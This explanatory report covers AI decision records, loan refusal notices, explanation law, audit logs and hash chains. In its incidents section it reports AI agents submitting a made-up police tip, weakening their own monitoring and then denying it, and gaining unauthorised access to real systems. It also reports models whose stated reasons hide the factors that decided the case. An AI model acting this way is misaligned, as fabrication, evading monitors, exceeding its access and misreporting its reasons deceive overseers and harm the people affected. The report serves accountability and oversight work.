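In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave six cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in AI. The doctors could consult written recommendations from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with correct advice. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. AI training evidently did not prevent the doctors from following bad advice.

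This still leaves out the most important comparison for a reasoning log. Researchers would need to give doctors the same wrong recommendation with no reasoning, with reasoning that revealed the error, and with plausible reasoning that hid it. If doctors caught more errors only when the reasoning revealed them, hospitals would know that showing reasoning helps when it is informative. If doctors caught fewer errors with the misleading reasoning than with none, hospitals would also know that showing it carries a risk.

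Hospitals can measure whether their own reviewers exercise judgment without waiting for that trial. Nonalgorithmic reports an example from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the share rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians therefore approved about 58 percent of the cases the AI had not approved (22 out of every 38). This isn't necessarily the AI's error rate, because a system may be designed to pass uncertain cases to people. But it shows that human review often changed the outcome, and it can be calculated without reading a trace.

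Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals record which alerts and outputs their staff override and how long each review takes. For Reed's hospital, those records could be more revealing than Hale's note. If she had accepted 400 recommendations in a row, usually within a minute, and pharmacists had later corrected six of them, the hospital would have good reason to doubt that she was reviewing the basis for each recommendation.

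## Laws that require the actual reasons for a decision

Most of the banking and medical rules concern the records companies keep. Lending and data protection laws give people the right to know why a company refused them. A bank could meet a logging duty by accurately recording an AI's false explanation for refusing a loan, but it may break the law if it gives the applicant that explanation.

### Specific reasons under Regulation B

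The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, religion, national origin, sex and several other characteristics. Amendments in 1976 also required them to explain refusals. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces two purposes for this requirement in the law's history. It was meant to make lenders less likely to discriminate, and to show applicants where they fell short and let them correct errors.

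Regulation B contains the detailed rules. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), normally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days, in which case the lender has 30 days to answer. The reasons must include the principal ones. Saying that the applicant didn't meet the lender's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

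The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender can simply list "length of residence", for example, without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. A notice can therefore be much shorter than a reasoning trace.

The commentary treats credit scores and human judgment separately. With a credit score, the lender can name only factors that the system scored, and must not leave out a principal one. With a "judgmental system", the reasons must relate to what the person making the decision actually reviewed. Regulation B puts every method that isn't a statistically sound credit score in the second group, which probably includes a loan agent built on a language model. The agent is not a person, but the general rule covers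 the factors the lender considered, and the lender's software processed the whole file. A bank would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that the loan officer who approved the refusal made the decision and reviewed only the summary.

Many banks could screen applicants with a credit score first and an agent second. The reasons for a refusal must then come from the stage the applicant failed. If she passed the credit score stage but the agent refused her, the bank has to find out which factors the agent used.

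Decisions made by fixed rules are much easier to explain. If ordinary software refuses every applicant whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of income, before the agent sees the file, the bank knows the reason for each of those refusals and must disclose it. Moving hard limits from the agent's instructions into such software would give the bank accurate reasons for those refusals without a reasoning trace.

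### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it explained that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give accurate reasons. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), it warned that ticking a reason on an official sample form is enough only if that reason is specific and was a principal reason for the decision. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. Many compliance guides still cite the two circulars.

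The duty has not changed. Shanklin and colleagues note that the withdrawal did not affect the statute or the official commentary. The regulation's appendix also still includes the warning about sample forms. According to the copy on CustomsMobile, a lender can't satisfy the rule by ticking a reason it did not actually use.

A rule in force since 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau will no longer use statistical analyses of such harm under the Act. Treating people differently because of a protected characteristic is still illegal. The change arguably makes accurate notices more important, because a pattern across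 thousands of refusals now counts for less and each applicant has more need to know why the lender refused her.

However, supervisors may not look closely. Better Markets, an advocacy group, complained in November that the OCC's new AI framework ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

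From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). An event log could supply much of that data, including a postcode that does not appear in the trace.

### A refusal notice written from the trace

Suppose Elena Marsh had applied to an American bank, with the same figures in dollars, and a compliance officer had to write her notice from the thirty-word summary alone. It might read:

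> We are unable to approve your application for a loan of $15,000. The principal reason is that your debt payments are too high in relation to your income.

The officer would add the bank's name and address, the standard paragraph on discrimination, the name of the responsible federal agency, and the disclosures that apply when a lender uses a credit report. The result would look like a model notice, and the official sample forms include nearly the same reason.

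Suppose the bank reruns Marsh's application many times. When it lowers her debt payments to 35 percent of her income and changes nothing else, the agent still refuses her. When it restores the debts and changes only her postcode, the agent approves her and writes that her steady job outweighs the debt ratio. The postcode decided the case, so the notice is false, even though the ratio in the summary matches the figures the agent used. Marsh might spend a year paying off debts, reapply and be refused again.

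Real models have behaved similarly. In tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, a sentence about religion changed how Claude Sonnet 4 assessed the same debt ratio. In the same tests, Google's Gemma 3 27B approved applications that suggested good English 4.8 percentage points more often than versions that suggested poor English, but its traces seldom cited language as a reason. A notice based on one of those traces would probably give a financial reason. English proficiency is also closely linked to national origin, which lenders must not hold against an applicant.

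If the agent relied on the income in Marsh's form, the notice gives its true reason, even though the figure is wrong. Marsh could see that the bank thinks her debts are too high for her income, check the calculation and send her payslips again. Congress intended such notices to make this kind of correction possible. She could not challenge the use of her postcode if the notice never mentioned it.

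The law's deterrent effect also depends on lenders knowing their own reasons. A loan officer who refuses an applicant because of her religion knows that a notice blaming her debts is a lie, but a compliance officer who copies a model's summary may believe it. In that case, the duty to explain does little to discourage discrimination.

The 30-day limit gives the bank time to test its reasons before sending them. If the bank initially tells applicants that they can request reasons, it could run individual tests only for those who do.

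### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a similar right. Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in a case about a phone contract.

According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrets protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

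The agency lost in 2019, when the Austrian court found that CK still couldn't understand how it had reached her score. It had told her little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. The agency provided nothing further, but Vienna's city council refused to enforce the ruling because it thought the agency had done enough, so CK sued again.

The second court asked an expert what information the woman who was scored would need. The expert listed the personal data the agency had used, the formula, the value the agency gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check that information, the agency would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

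The court had good reason to want a check, because the information the agency had given CK suggested that her credit was very good, yet the agency had actually assessed her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. The agency seemed to have explained a different calculation from the one that led to her being refused.

The CJEU ruled that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The agency had to give a concise, easily understood explanation, however complex its system was. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the agency's actual assessment differed from the one it had described to her, it had to explain the difference. The CJEU added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

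A raw reasoning trace of 2,100 tokens would probably fail this test for the same reason as a description of every step, even if it were faithful. A thirty-word summary is short enough, but the bank doesn't know whether it describes what the agent actually did. An explanation of how different data would have changed the decision works much better. "We would have approved you if your debt payments had been below 40 percent of your income" is easy to understand, and the bank can check it before sending it. If Marsh's postcode had decided the case, the check would show that this explanation was wrong.

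The judgment also mentions a separate right to see one's personal data and check that it is correct. Marsh could use it to find the income figure of 4,000 euros. The right also covers data that a company generates about a person, such as a credit profile, so she could probably obtain the bank's summary, which describes her income and debts. Even with the summary, she would not know why the agent refused her.

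The court also ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see by weighing the interests in each case. Austria therefore could not keep a law that generally excluded access whenever it would reveal a secret.

This procedure works only if the company has the information. Marsh's bank could give a judge its encrypted copy of the trace, but the judge couldn't read it. The GDPR also allows authorities to demand information from processors, which are companies that handle personal data on another company's behalf. If the model's developer is a processor and has not deleted the raw trace, an authority could ask for it.

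The bank might also argue that the right doesn't apply because a loan officer approved the refusal, so the decision was not fully automated, but the officer's eleven-second review makes that hard to believe. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to an agent whose refusals officers almost always approve.

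### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act may require an explanation when a person really did make the decision with an AI system's help. Under *Article 86* of the Act, people can ask the deployer of most high-risk systems for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, if they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it matters most for decisions that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't cover.

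Marsh's bank could describe the agent's role from its event log, but the main elements of the decision are harder to describe. An account of elements that played no part would not explain the decision the bank took, though the bank might claim that any plausible account is enough because Article 86 does not include the words "actually applied". BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Marsh could not challenge the use of her postcode if the bank told her only about her debts.

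It is unclear whether she could use this right yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives a start date of 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the July amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections don't include Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. But as with incident reporting, the bank could argue that the right has no effect until the postponed rules defining high-risk systems apply.

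### Feature attribution and its errors

Lenders that use statistical models already have another way to choose the reasons for a notice: feature attribution, which calculates how much each input contributed to a model's result. Shanklin and colleagues examine a version that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for refusal notices and that the bank later tried to patent.

The method compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile. It starts from the reference, switches one factor at a time to the applicant's value, and records how much the risk score changes at each step. Because the result can depend on the order, it repeats this for every possible order and takes the average:

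share of factor j = average over all orders of (score just after switching j − score just before)

These averages are called Shapley values, and they add up exactly to the difference between the two scores. The bank then names the factors with the largest shares.

An example from Shanklin and colleagues shows how this can mislead an applicant. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise her risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The short history adds nothing in the half of the orderings where it comes before high credit use, and 4 in the half where it comes after, so its share is the average, 2.

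| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in the score if she corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the other factors would help her more, and if the bank had the wrong figure for her use of credit, the notice would not prompt her to check it.

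Changing one factor at a time has the opposite weakness. Suppose Marsh's debt ratio and her postcode were each enough for a refusal. If the bank changed only one of them, the agent would still refuse her, and the bank could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The bank would have to change both together to see their effect.

Researchers' measures of faithfulness also give conflicting results in this situation. Sufficiency measures whether the factors named in the explanation support the result on their own. Comprehensiveness measures how far the result changes when those factors are removed. A notice that named only Marsh's debt ratio would score high on sufficiency, because the ratio alone leads to a refusal, but low on comprehensiveness, because without the ratio, the postcode would still lead to one. Shanklin and colleagues prove that common measures can rank the same two explanations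 in opposite orders. They conclude that an auditor has to justify the choice of measure by the purpose of the explanation.

The choice of reference profile also affects which reasons an applicant is given. One method in the official commentary compares the applicant with people who only just passed. The Wells Fargo researchers allow that kind of comparison, but their illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. An applicant with eight years of credit history might compare well with people who only just passed but badly with a profile that has twenty years, so her credit history would count as a weakness only in the second comparison. Shanklin and colleagues reasonably prefer a reference close to the pass mark, because the applicant wants to know what kept her from approval.

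Grouping inputs can also hide the specific reason for a decision. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large share for a group of credit card data does not show whether the problem was high use of the available credit, a high balance or a low limit. The bank may therefore not know which reason to write, even when the shares add up exactly.

The calculation also takes more computation for a language model. With six groups of factors, the method needs 64 evaluations for each reference profile. If the bank ran its agent 20 times per evaluation to average out the randomness, it would need 1,280 runs per profile to explain one refusal. It would also have to decide what counts as a neutral payslip or cover letter.

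Even so, feature attribution suits a refusal notice better than a trace does. It measures how the result changes with the inputs, so it can detect the influence of a postcode that never appears in the trace, as long as the postcode is among the factors tested. A trace may occasionally include a factor that nobody thought to test, so a bank could use its traces to add to the list of factors, then choose the reasons for the notice from the test results.

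### The company that must explain and the company with the records

To run these tests, a bank needs to recreate the decision. Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the legal duty often lacks the evidence to do this. An AI decision may depend on a model, a cloud service, several databases and the company's own rules, all controlled by different organisations. Companies often log what they send to an AI service and what it returns, but not the model version, the full prompt, the documents the system retrieved or the thresholds it applied. A supplier may also update or replace the model, so a system that a bank tested in spring can behave differently in autumn.

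American law has long distinguished the company that supplies the data from the one that must explain the decision. When a lender relies on a credit report, its notice must state that the credit bureau did not make the decision and can't give the reasons for it (*Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022*, Consumer Compliance Outlook). This works because the applicant can ask the bureau about the data and the lender about the decision. A lender that rents a language model may not know the reasons either, but it must still provide them, because using another company's model does not remove the duty (JD Supra note, 2022).

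In CK's case, the credit agency had designed its own scoring system, so it could have explained the calculation. The developer of a language model is less able to explain a loan refusal. It has the model and perhaps the raw trace, but it may know nothing about the bank's lending rule or the files the bank's agent opened. Even if it had all this information, it could not determine the cause of the refusal from the trace.

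Rerunning its agent would therefore help Marsh's bank more than decrypting the old trace. To make that possible, the bank can save the full prompt, every document the agent received, and the version identifiers missing from its event log. It also needs a contract that keeps the same model version available for as long as applicants can challenge their refusals. Regulation B requires lenders to keep the information they used to evaluate a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying the applicant, but it does not require a supplier to keep the model available for that period.

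## Reconstructing what an AI agent did after an incident

A lender that has to explain a refusal knows which decision to look at, but after an incident, a company may first have to find out what its AI agent did. Sometimes it doesn't yet know that anything went wrong. On 3 December 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people and AI systems did.

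### The Justice Department's memorandum

The Department of Justice (2026) announced the memorandum as guidance for evaluating compliance programmes, which are companies' internal systems for preventing and detecting crime. Prosecutors consider these programmes when deciding whether to charge a company.

*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes the price in a supplier contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight without any employee taking part. If investigators looked into the deal, they would want to know what the agent did and what instructions, decisions and warnings came from the people around it. The company would need the manager's prompt, the agent's permissions, any alerts that staff received, the emails and the order itself.

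The human side of the record matters because AI doesn't change what prosecutors have to prove, the first of the memorandum's six principles. Unexpected behaviour by an agent is not in itself a crime, but a company can't escape liability by handing a task to one. Many offences require that a person acted knowingly or deliberately avoided finding out. If the agent's trace contained the line "the manager wants us to fix prices with the other supplier", investigators would have a good lead, but they would still need the manager's prompt or messages to find out whether the manager had asked for that.

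Prosecutors are to look at what a company allowed its AI agent to do, who was responsible for supervising it, and whether the controls suited the risks. Instructions to "follow the law" are not enough alone. Misconduct does not by itself prove that the controls were ineffective, and prosecutors may find controls deficient without treating that as proof of criminal intent. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, quotes a passage under which companies get credit for detecting misconduct early enough to correct and report it. A company that stored its logs for years and never searched them would struggle to earn that credit.

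The fifth principle deals with records. Its sample questions include whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. For the overnight order, one software supplier might hold the emails and another the booking. If the company's systems automatically deleted logs after 30 days, the company would need a way to stop the deletion.

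If a company chose zero data retention, under which the AI provider generally keeps no prompts or outputs, prosecutors should also ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence.

The memorandum, which the department may revise, creates no new legal obligations and doesn't require any particular technology, testing method, recordkeeping procedure or compliance structure. A company therefore doesn't violate it by failing to keep reasoning traces, but has to decide for itself which records would give a reliable account. Several incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026 help with that decision.

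### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't easily check most of the cases. The Philadelphia police have publicly confirmed part of one case.

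According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and included a police tip form. The model submitted a tip saying it might have information and that "I recall seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page.

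Four records establish most of what happened:

- The model's instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms.
- The web page contained no description of a suspect for anyone to match.
- The submitted text contains the false claim.
- The police department's record has the tip's date, 18 July. The department marked the tip as spam and did not pass it on for investigation.

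We can tell that the tip was false without the model's reasoning, because a language model can't have seen anyone on a street in Philadelphia. The tip was itself an account of an event, and the model made it up. A trace might help explain why. It may suggest that the model treated the form as an exercise, or that it recognised that a detective could read the message. Anthropic could then test that explanation by repeating the task on a copy of the page with a clear warning that the form was real.

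The instructions are as important as the submitted text because they show that the test's designers had thought about harmful actions and left this one out. A prosecutor would want this kind of fact under the memorandum.

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Almost twelve weeks passed between the tip and Anthropic's public report. Anyone who looked for the model's message could have found it throughout that time, so better logging alone would not have shortened the delay. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

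### An agent that denied what it had done

On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal system for detecting misbehaviour. The incidents happened during internal coding tasks, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents later denied doing so.

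OpenAI needed evidence from outside the agent's account, such as a record of its commands or the changed state of the monitoring system, to know that the denial was false. An investigator with only the agent's statement might have closed the case.

The denial came after the event, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition, so it is not a reasoning trace. It is also weak evidence that the agent meant to deceive anyone, because a model that no longer has the earlier steps in its context may produce a plausible answer instead. Still, one statement known to be false gives investigators good reason to check the agent's other reports against the event log.

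Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that the cause of the agents' behavior is still unknown. According to ABC News, OpenAI suggested that the agents might just have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI can read its own models' raw traces and run the models again, while a bank with a thirty-word summary can't do either. If OpenAI could establish what its agents did but not why, companies that rent a model should expect the same difficulty.

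If an agent has permission to change the software that records its actions, the event log may be missing when investigators need it. The logging software should therefore run where the agent can't access it, as it does in *EPISTEME*.

### Finding an incident months later

Anthropic found past incidents only because it had kept its transcripts, the records of what its models did during tests. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reports three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April.

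That review covered about 141,000 transcripts. Because there were so many, Anthropic relied on AI agents to search for the relevant ones, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

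| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Would a 30-day log still exist? | Would a six-month log still exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | 18 July | About two months later | No | Yes |
| Earliest of the three cases reported in July | April | Late July | No | Yes |
| Fourth unauthorised access | January | August | No | No |

Six months is also the minimum time that the EU AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept. A company that kept its transcripts for exactly six months would have lost those from the January case just before it had a reason to check them.

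Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe or worse.

This is encouraging, but four known incidents are too few to show how many the search would miss. If it catches each incident with probability c, independently of the others, its chance of catching all four is

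c⁴

If c is 0.47, that chance is still about 5 percent, so a search that missed slightly more than half of all incidents could have passed this check with some luck. Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like before it ran the wider search, which makes them an easier test than unknown ones. A model did the final review, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that models can be too lenient.

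The four incidents also show how a faithful trace can mislead an investigator. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. If Claude wrote that its target was simulated, the statement may have accurately reflected its reasoning but would still have been false. Investigators needed evidence such as network addresses to find out that the systems were real.

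### A hash chain with three entries

A record that a company keeps for years is useful only if investigators can tell whether someone has changed it. Marsh's bank controls its own event log, so its staff could edit an entry after she complained. A hash chain makes such edits easier to detect.

A hash function turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and a small change to the text normally gives a very different one. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces 64 characters. A toy function with small numbers shows how the chain works:

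fingerprint = remainder when (31 × previous fingerprint + new figure) is divided by 997

Three entries from Marsh's log would look like this:

| Entry | Figure | Previous fingerprint stored in the entry | The entry's own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Income on the form | 4,000 | None, so the formula uses 0 | 12 |
| 2. Monthly debt payments | 1,920 | 12 | 298 |
| 3. Debt ratio in percent | 48 | 298 | 313 |

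For entry 2, the calculation is 31 × 12 + 1,920 = 2,292, which leaves a remainder of 298 when divided by 997. Entry 3 stores 298, which ties entry 3 to the exact contents of entry 2.

Now an employee wants the refusal to look better supported and changes the debt payments to 2,200 euros. The fingerprint of entry 2 becomes 578, but entry 3 still contains the old fingerprint, 298. Anyone who recalculates the chain will see that the two do not match.

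The employee can repair the break by writing 578 into entry 3. The ratio also has to change to 55 percent to match the new debts. The fingerprint of entry 3 then becomes 27, and the chain is consistent again. In a log with thousands of later entries, the employee would have to recalculate all of them, but software can do that quickly.

So a chain that stays entirely inside the bank offers little protection against someone with full access to it. The protection is much stronger if an outsider has a copy of the final fingerprint. An auditor who wrote down 313 on the day of the refusal would notice that the chain now ends in 27.

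The toy function also makes it far too easy to alter a figure undetected. Adding 997 leaves the fingerprint unchanged, so a debt of 1,920 euros has the same fingerprint as one of 2,917 euros. SHA-256 is meant to make finding such a substitute practically impossible.

An intact hash chain doesn't prove that a log is complete. If the bank's software never recorded that the agent opened Marsh's customer profile, the three entries would still fit together. Deleting entry 2 later would visibly break the chain, but deleting entry 3, the last one, would leave a shorter chain that was still valid. An investigator could detect that deletion only by checking the log against an outside copy of the last fingerprint, or by noticing that the log had no final entry marking the end of the session.

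The chain also doesn't prove that the entries are true. If Marsh's income was really 5,000 euros, the chain would still preserve the wrong figure. It would also preserve the summary of the agent's reasoning, including the unsupported statement that the agent "checked" her income. The bank could prove that nobody had altered that statement, but this wouldn't make it more reliable.

### Outside timestamps and a draft standard

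The bank can send its latest fingerprint to a time-stamping authority, a service that adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. The bank then doesn't need an auditor on site every day to write down fingerprints. It sends the service only the fingerprint, which reveals nothing about Marsh.

If the bank had the number 313 stamped at midnight after the refusal, it could later show that these three entries existed by then in exactly this form, but not that software wrote them at the moment of each event. If an employee had rewritten the log at six that evening, the false version would have been stamped. The bank can shorten the time available for such changes by requesting a stamp every few minutes or after every loan refusal.

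*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for agents that combines hash chains with optional digital signatures and outside timestamps. It is a single-author draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is a work in progress and expires in February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat compliance with it as a recognised mark of quality, but some of its ideas address problems in the cases above.

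Every entry has to state whether software wrote it before, during or after the action. An entry written afterwards can describe what happened but can't prove that any check took place first. If a bank's log contains a loan officer's approval of a refusal, an auditor needs to know whether the approval existed before the bank sent the refusal. For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, the draft requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message. If Haiku's test environment had worked this way, monitoring software would have had a chance to stop the police tip.

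The draft also provides a field for the component that wrote the entry. If the field is empty, readers are to assume that the agent recorded its own actions. Given OpenAI's experience, an investigator should give a log written by the agent itself much less weight than one written by separate software.

However, its list of required fields includes the version of the agent's software but not the name of the underlying language model, which is optional. A bank that recorded only the required fields might know which version of its loan agent refused Marsh but not which model to use for a counterfactual test.

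### The TRACE proposal

A hash chain protects whatever text a company puts into it. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) try to improve that text by replacing free-form reasoning with a record in fixed fields. The fields cover the system's claim, the kind of reasoning it needed, the evidence for it, what the system tested, what failed, what is missing, and the verdict. Under the proposal, an agent could not make a lasting change, such as storing a memory or starting on a plan, until this record existed.

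The paper illustrates this with a rescue operation during a flood. A prediction model predicts with high confidence that a plan will succeed, but its scores also show that the situation is unfamiliar. The system therefore puts the decision on hold in the record and requests one more observation, which a drone supplies. The system then adds a revised claim without erasing the old one, and approves a different part of the plan.

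A record like this might have helped Marsh. It would have had to list the evidence for her income, which was only the figure she had typed into the form. The field for missing evidence could have listed her payslips, and the system could have held the refusal until it had opened them. A loan officer could also check these fields against the event log much faster than they could check a raw trace of 2,100 tokens.

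Chang and Chang compare the record to an aircraft's flight recorder, which doesn't fly the plane but makes an investigation possible. The comparison is only partly right, because a flight recorder receives altitude and speed from instruments and doesn't depend on the pilot's explanation. If a language model fills in the fields of a TRACE record, it can list the debt ratio as evidence and leave out the postcode, as models do in ordinary traces. The record's structure makes the stated reasons easier to check but doesn't independently measure the real ones. The flood case is also invented, and Chang and Chang leave a full experiment to future work.

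### Keeping records and deleting them

The incidents at Anthropic are a strong argument for keeping transcripts for a long time, because nobody knew in January that anyone would need that month's transcripts. Democratic accountability is another reason to keep records when the user is a government. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that US agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight if they fail to create records of their dealings with AI.

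US federal agencies have some freedom over which AI records they keep. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that using an AI platform doesn't automatically create a federal record. Whether the material becomes one depends on what happens to it, for instance whether the agency relies on it in a decision, sends it to others or adds it to an agency system. Agencies may destroy some AI records as soon as they no longer need them, and "intermediary" records once they have created the record that follows.

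An agency might use an AI system to draft a letter refusing a permit, and delete the draft after sending a corrected version. Deleting it is reasonable if an official had already made the decision. If the official instead adopted the system's recommendation, the prompt and the recommendation are much more important, because a court may need them to see what the official asked and how the system answered.

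The GDPR, however, requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. The right has exceptions, including for data that a company needs for legal claims or has a legal duty to keep. Marsh's event log contains her income, debts and postcode. A raw trace could be more intrusive, since a model may repeat much of an applicant's file and add guesses, perhaps about the applicant's health or ethnic origin. Every stored copy could also be stolen.

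Sharif's draft is meant to reconcile the two aims by storing fingerprints of the inputs and outputs instead of the full text. If the bank later produces an application form, an auditor can calculate its fingerprint to confirm that the agent received that form. But nobody can reconstruct the form from its fingerprint. If the bank has deleted the form, the log proves only that the agent received something.

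Fingerprints don't always hide the data. Someone who knows that an entry contains only a monthly income can calculate the fingerprint of every amount from 1 to 20,000 euros and see which one matches. Longer documents are much harder to guess.

When a person has the right to erasure, the draft lets a company replace the contents of an entry with a deletion marker that keeps the chain intact. An auditor can still see that an entry existed and that the company erased it. A company could use privacy as an excuse to remove an embarrassing entry, so an investigator who finds a marker should ask for the erasure request and compare the dates. If Marsh never requested erasure, and the bank erased the entry about her postcode a week after she complained, the marker would be suspicious.

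Zero data retention covers only the provider's copy, although it looks like the sharpest conflict with the Justice Department's memorandum. Marsh's bank could have such a contract with the model's developer and still save on its own servers the records it would need to reconstruct what the agent did and rerun the case.

The bank would lose the readable raw trace if the developer returns the reasoning only in encrypted form and keeps no copy. That trace could have given an investigator some useful leads, but it would not have proved why the agent refused her. The bank would also lose an independent copy of the prompts and outputs, which would have helped to show whether the bank had edited its own copy. Outside timestamps can replace part of that protection.

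A sensible policy would keep different records for different periods. A bank could keep the event log and model version for as long as customers can bring claims, and delete raw traces much sooner unless someone complains. Some traces would then be gone before anyone discovered a problem, but losing them is easier to defend than losing event logs, because an investigator can still reconstruct the agent's actions without the traces.

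It is unclear how American prosecutors will treat a company that deleted records to comply with privacy law, and Robinson lists this among the points to watch. Such a company would be in a better position if it had recorded its reasons for each retention period before the investigation began and had stopped automatic deletion as soon as it learned of the incident.

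## Admitting a reasoning log in court

A company that has kept its logs may want to use them in court, or may have to give them to someone who is suing it. In US federal courts, the Federal Rules of Evidence determine whether the judge or jury can consider them. No rule mentions reasoning logs, so judges have to apply rules meant for witnesses, documents and simpler machines.

Suppose Elena Marsh sues the American version of her bank for discrimination, arguing that it refused her because of her postcode, a proxy for her ethnic origin. The bank offers the thirty-word summary of the agent's trace as evidence that it refused her because of her debts.

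### Relevance and purpose

Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less likely. The summary probably meets this standard, because models sometimes state their real reasons. The judge can still exclude it under Rule 403 if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Marsh could argue that jurors would read the summary as they would a colleague's honest account of a decision.

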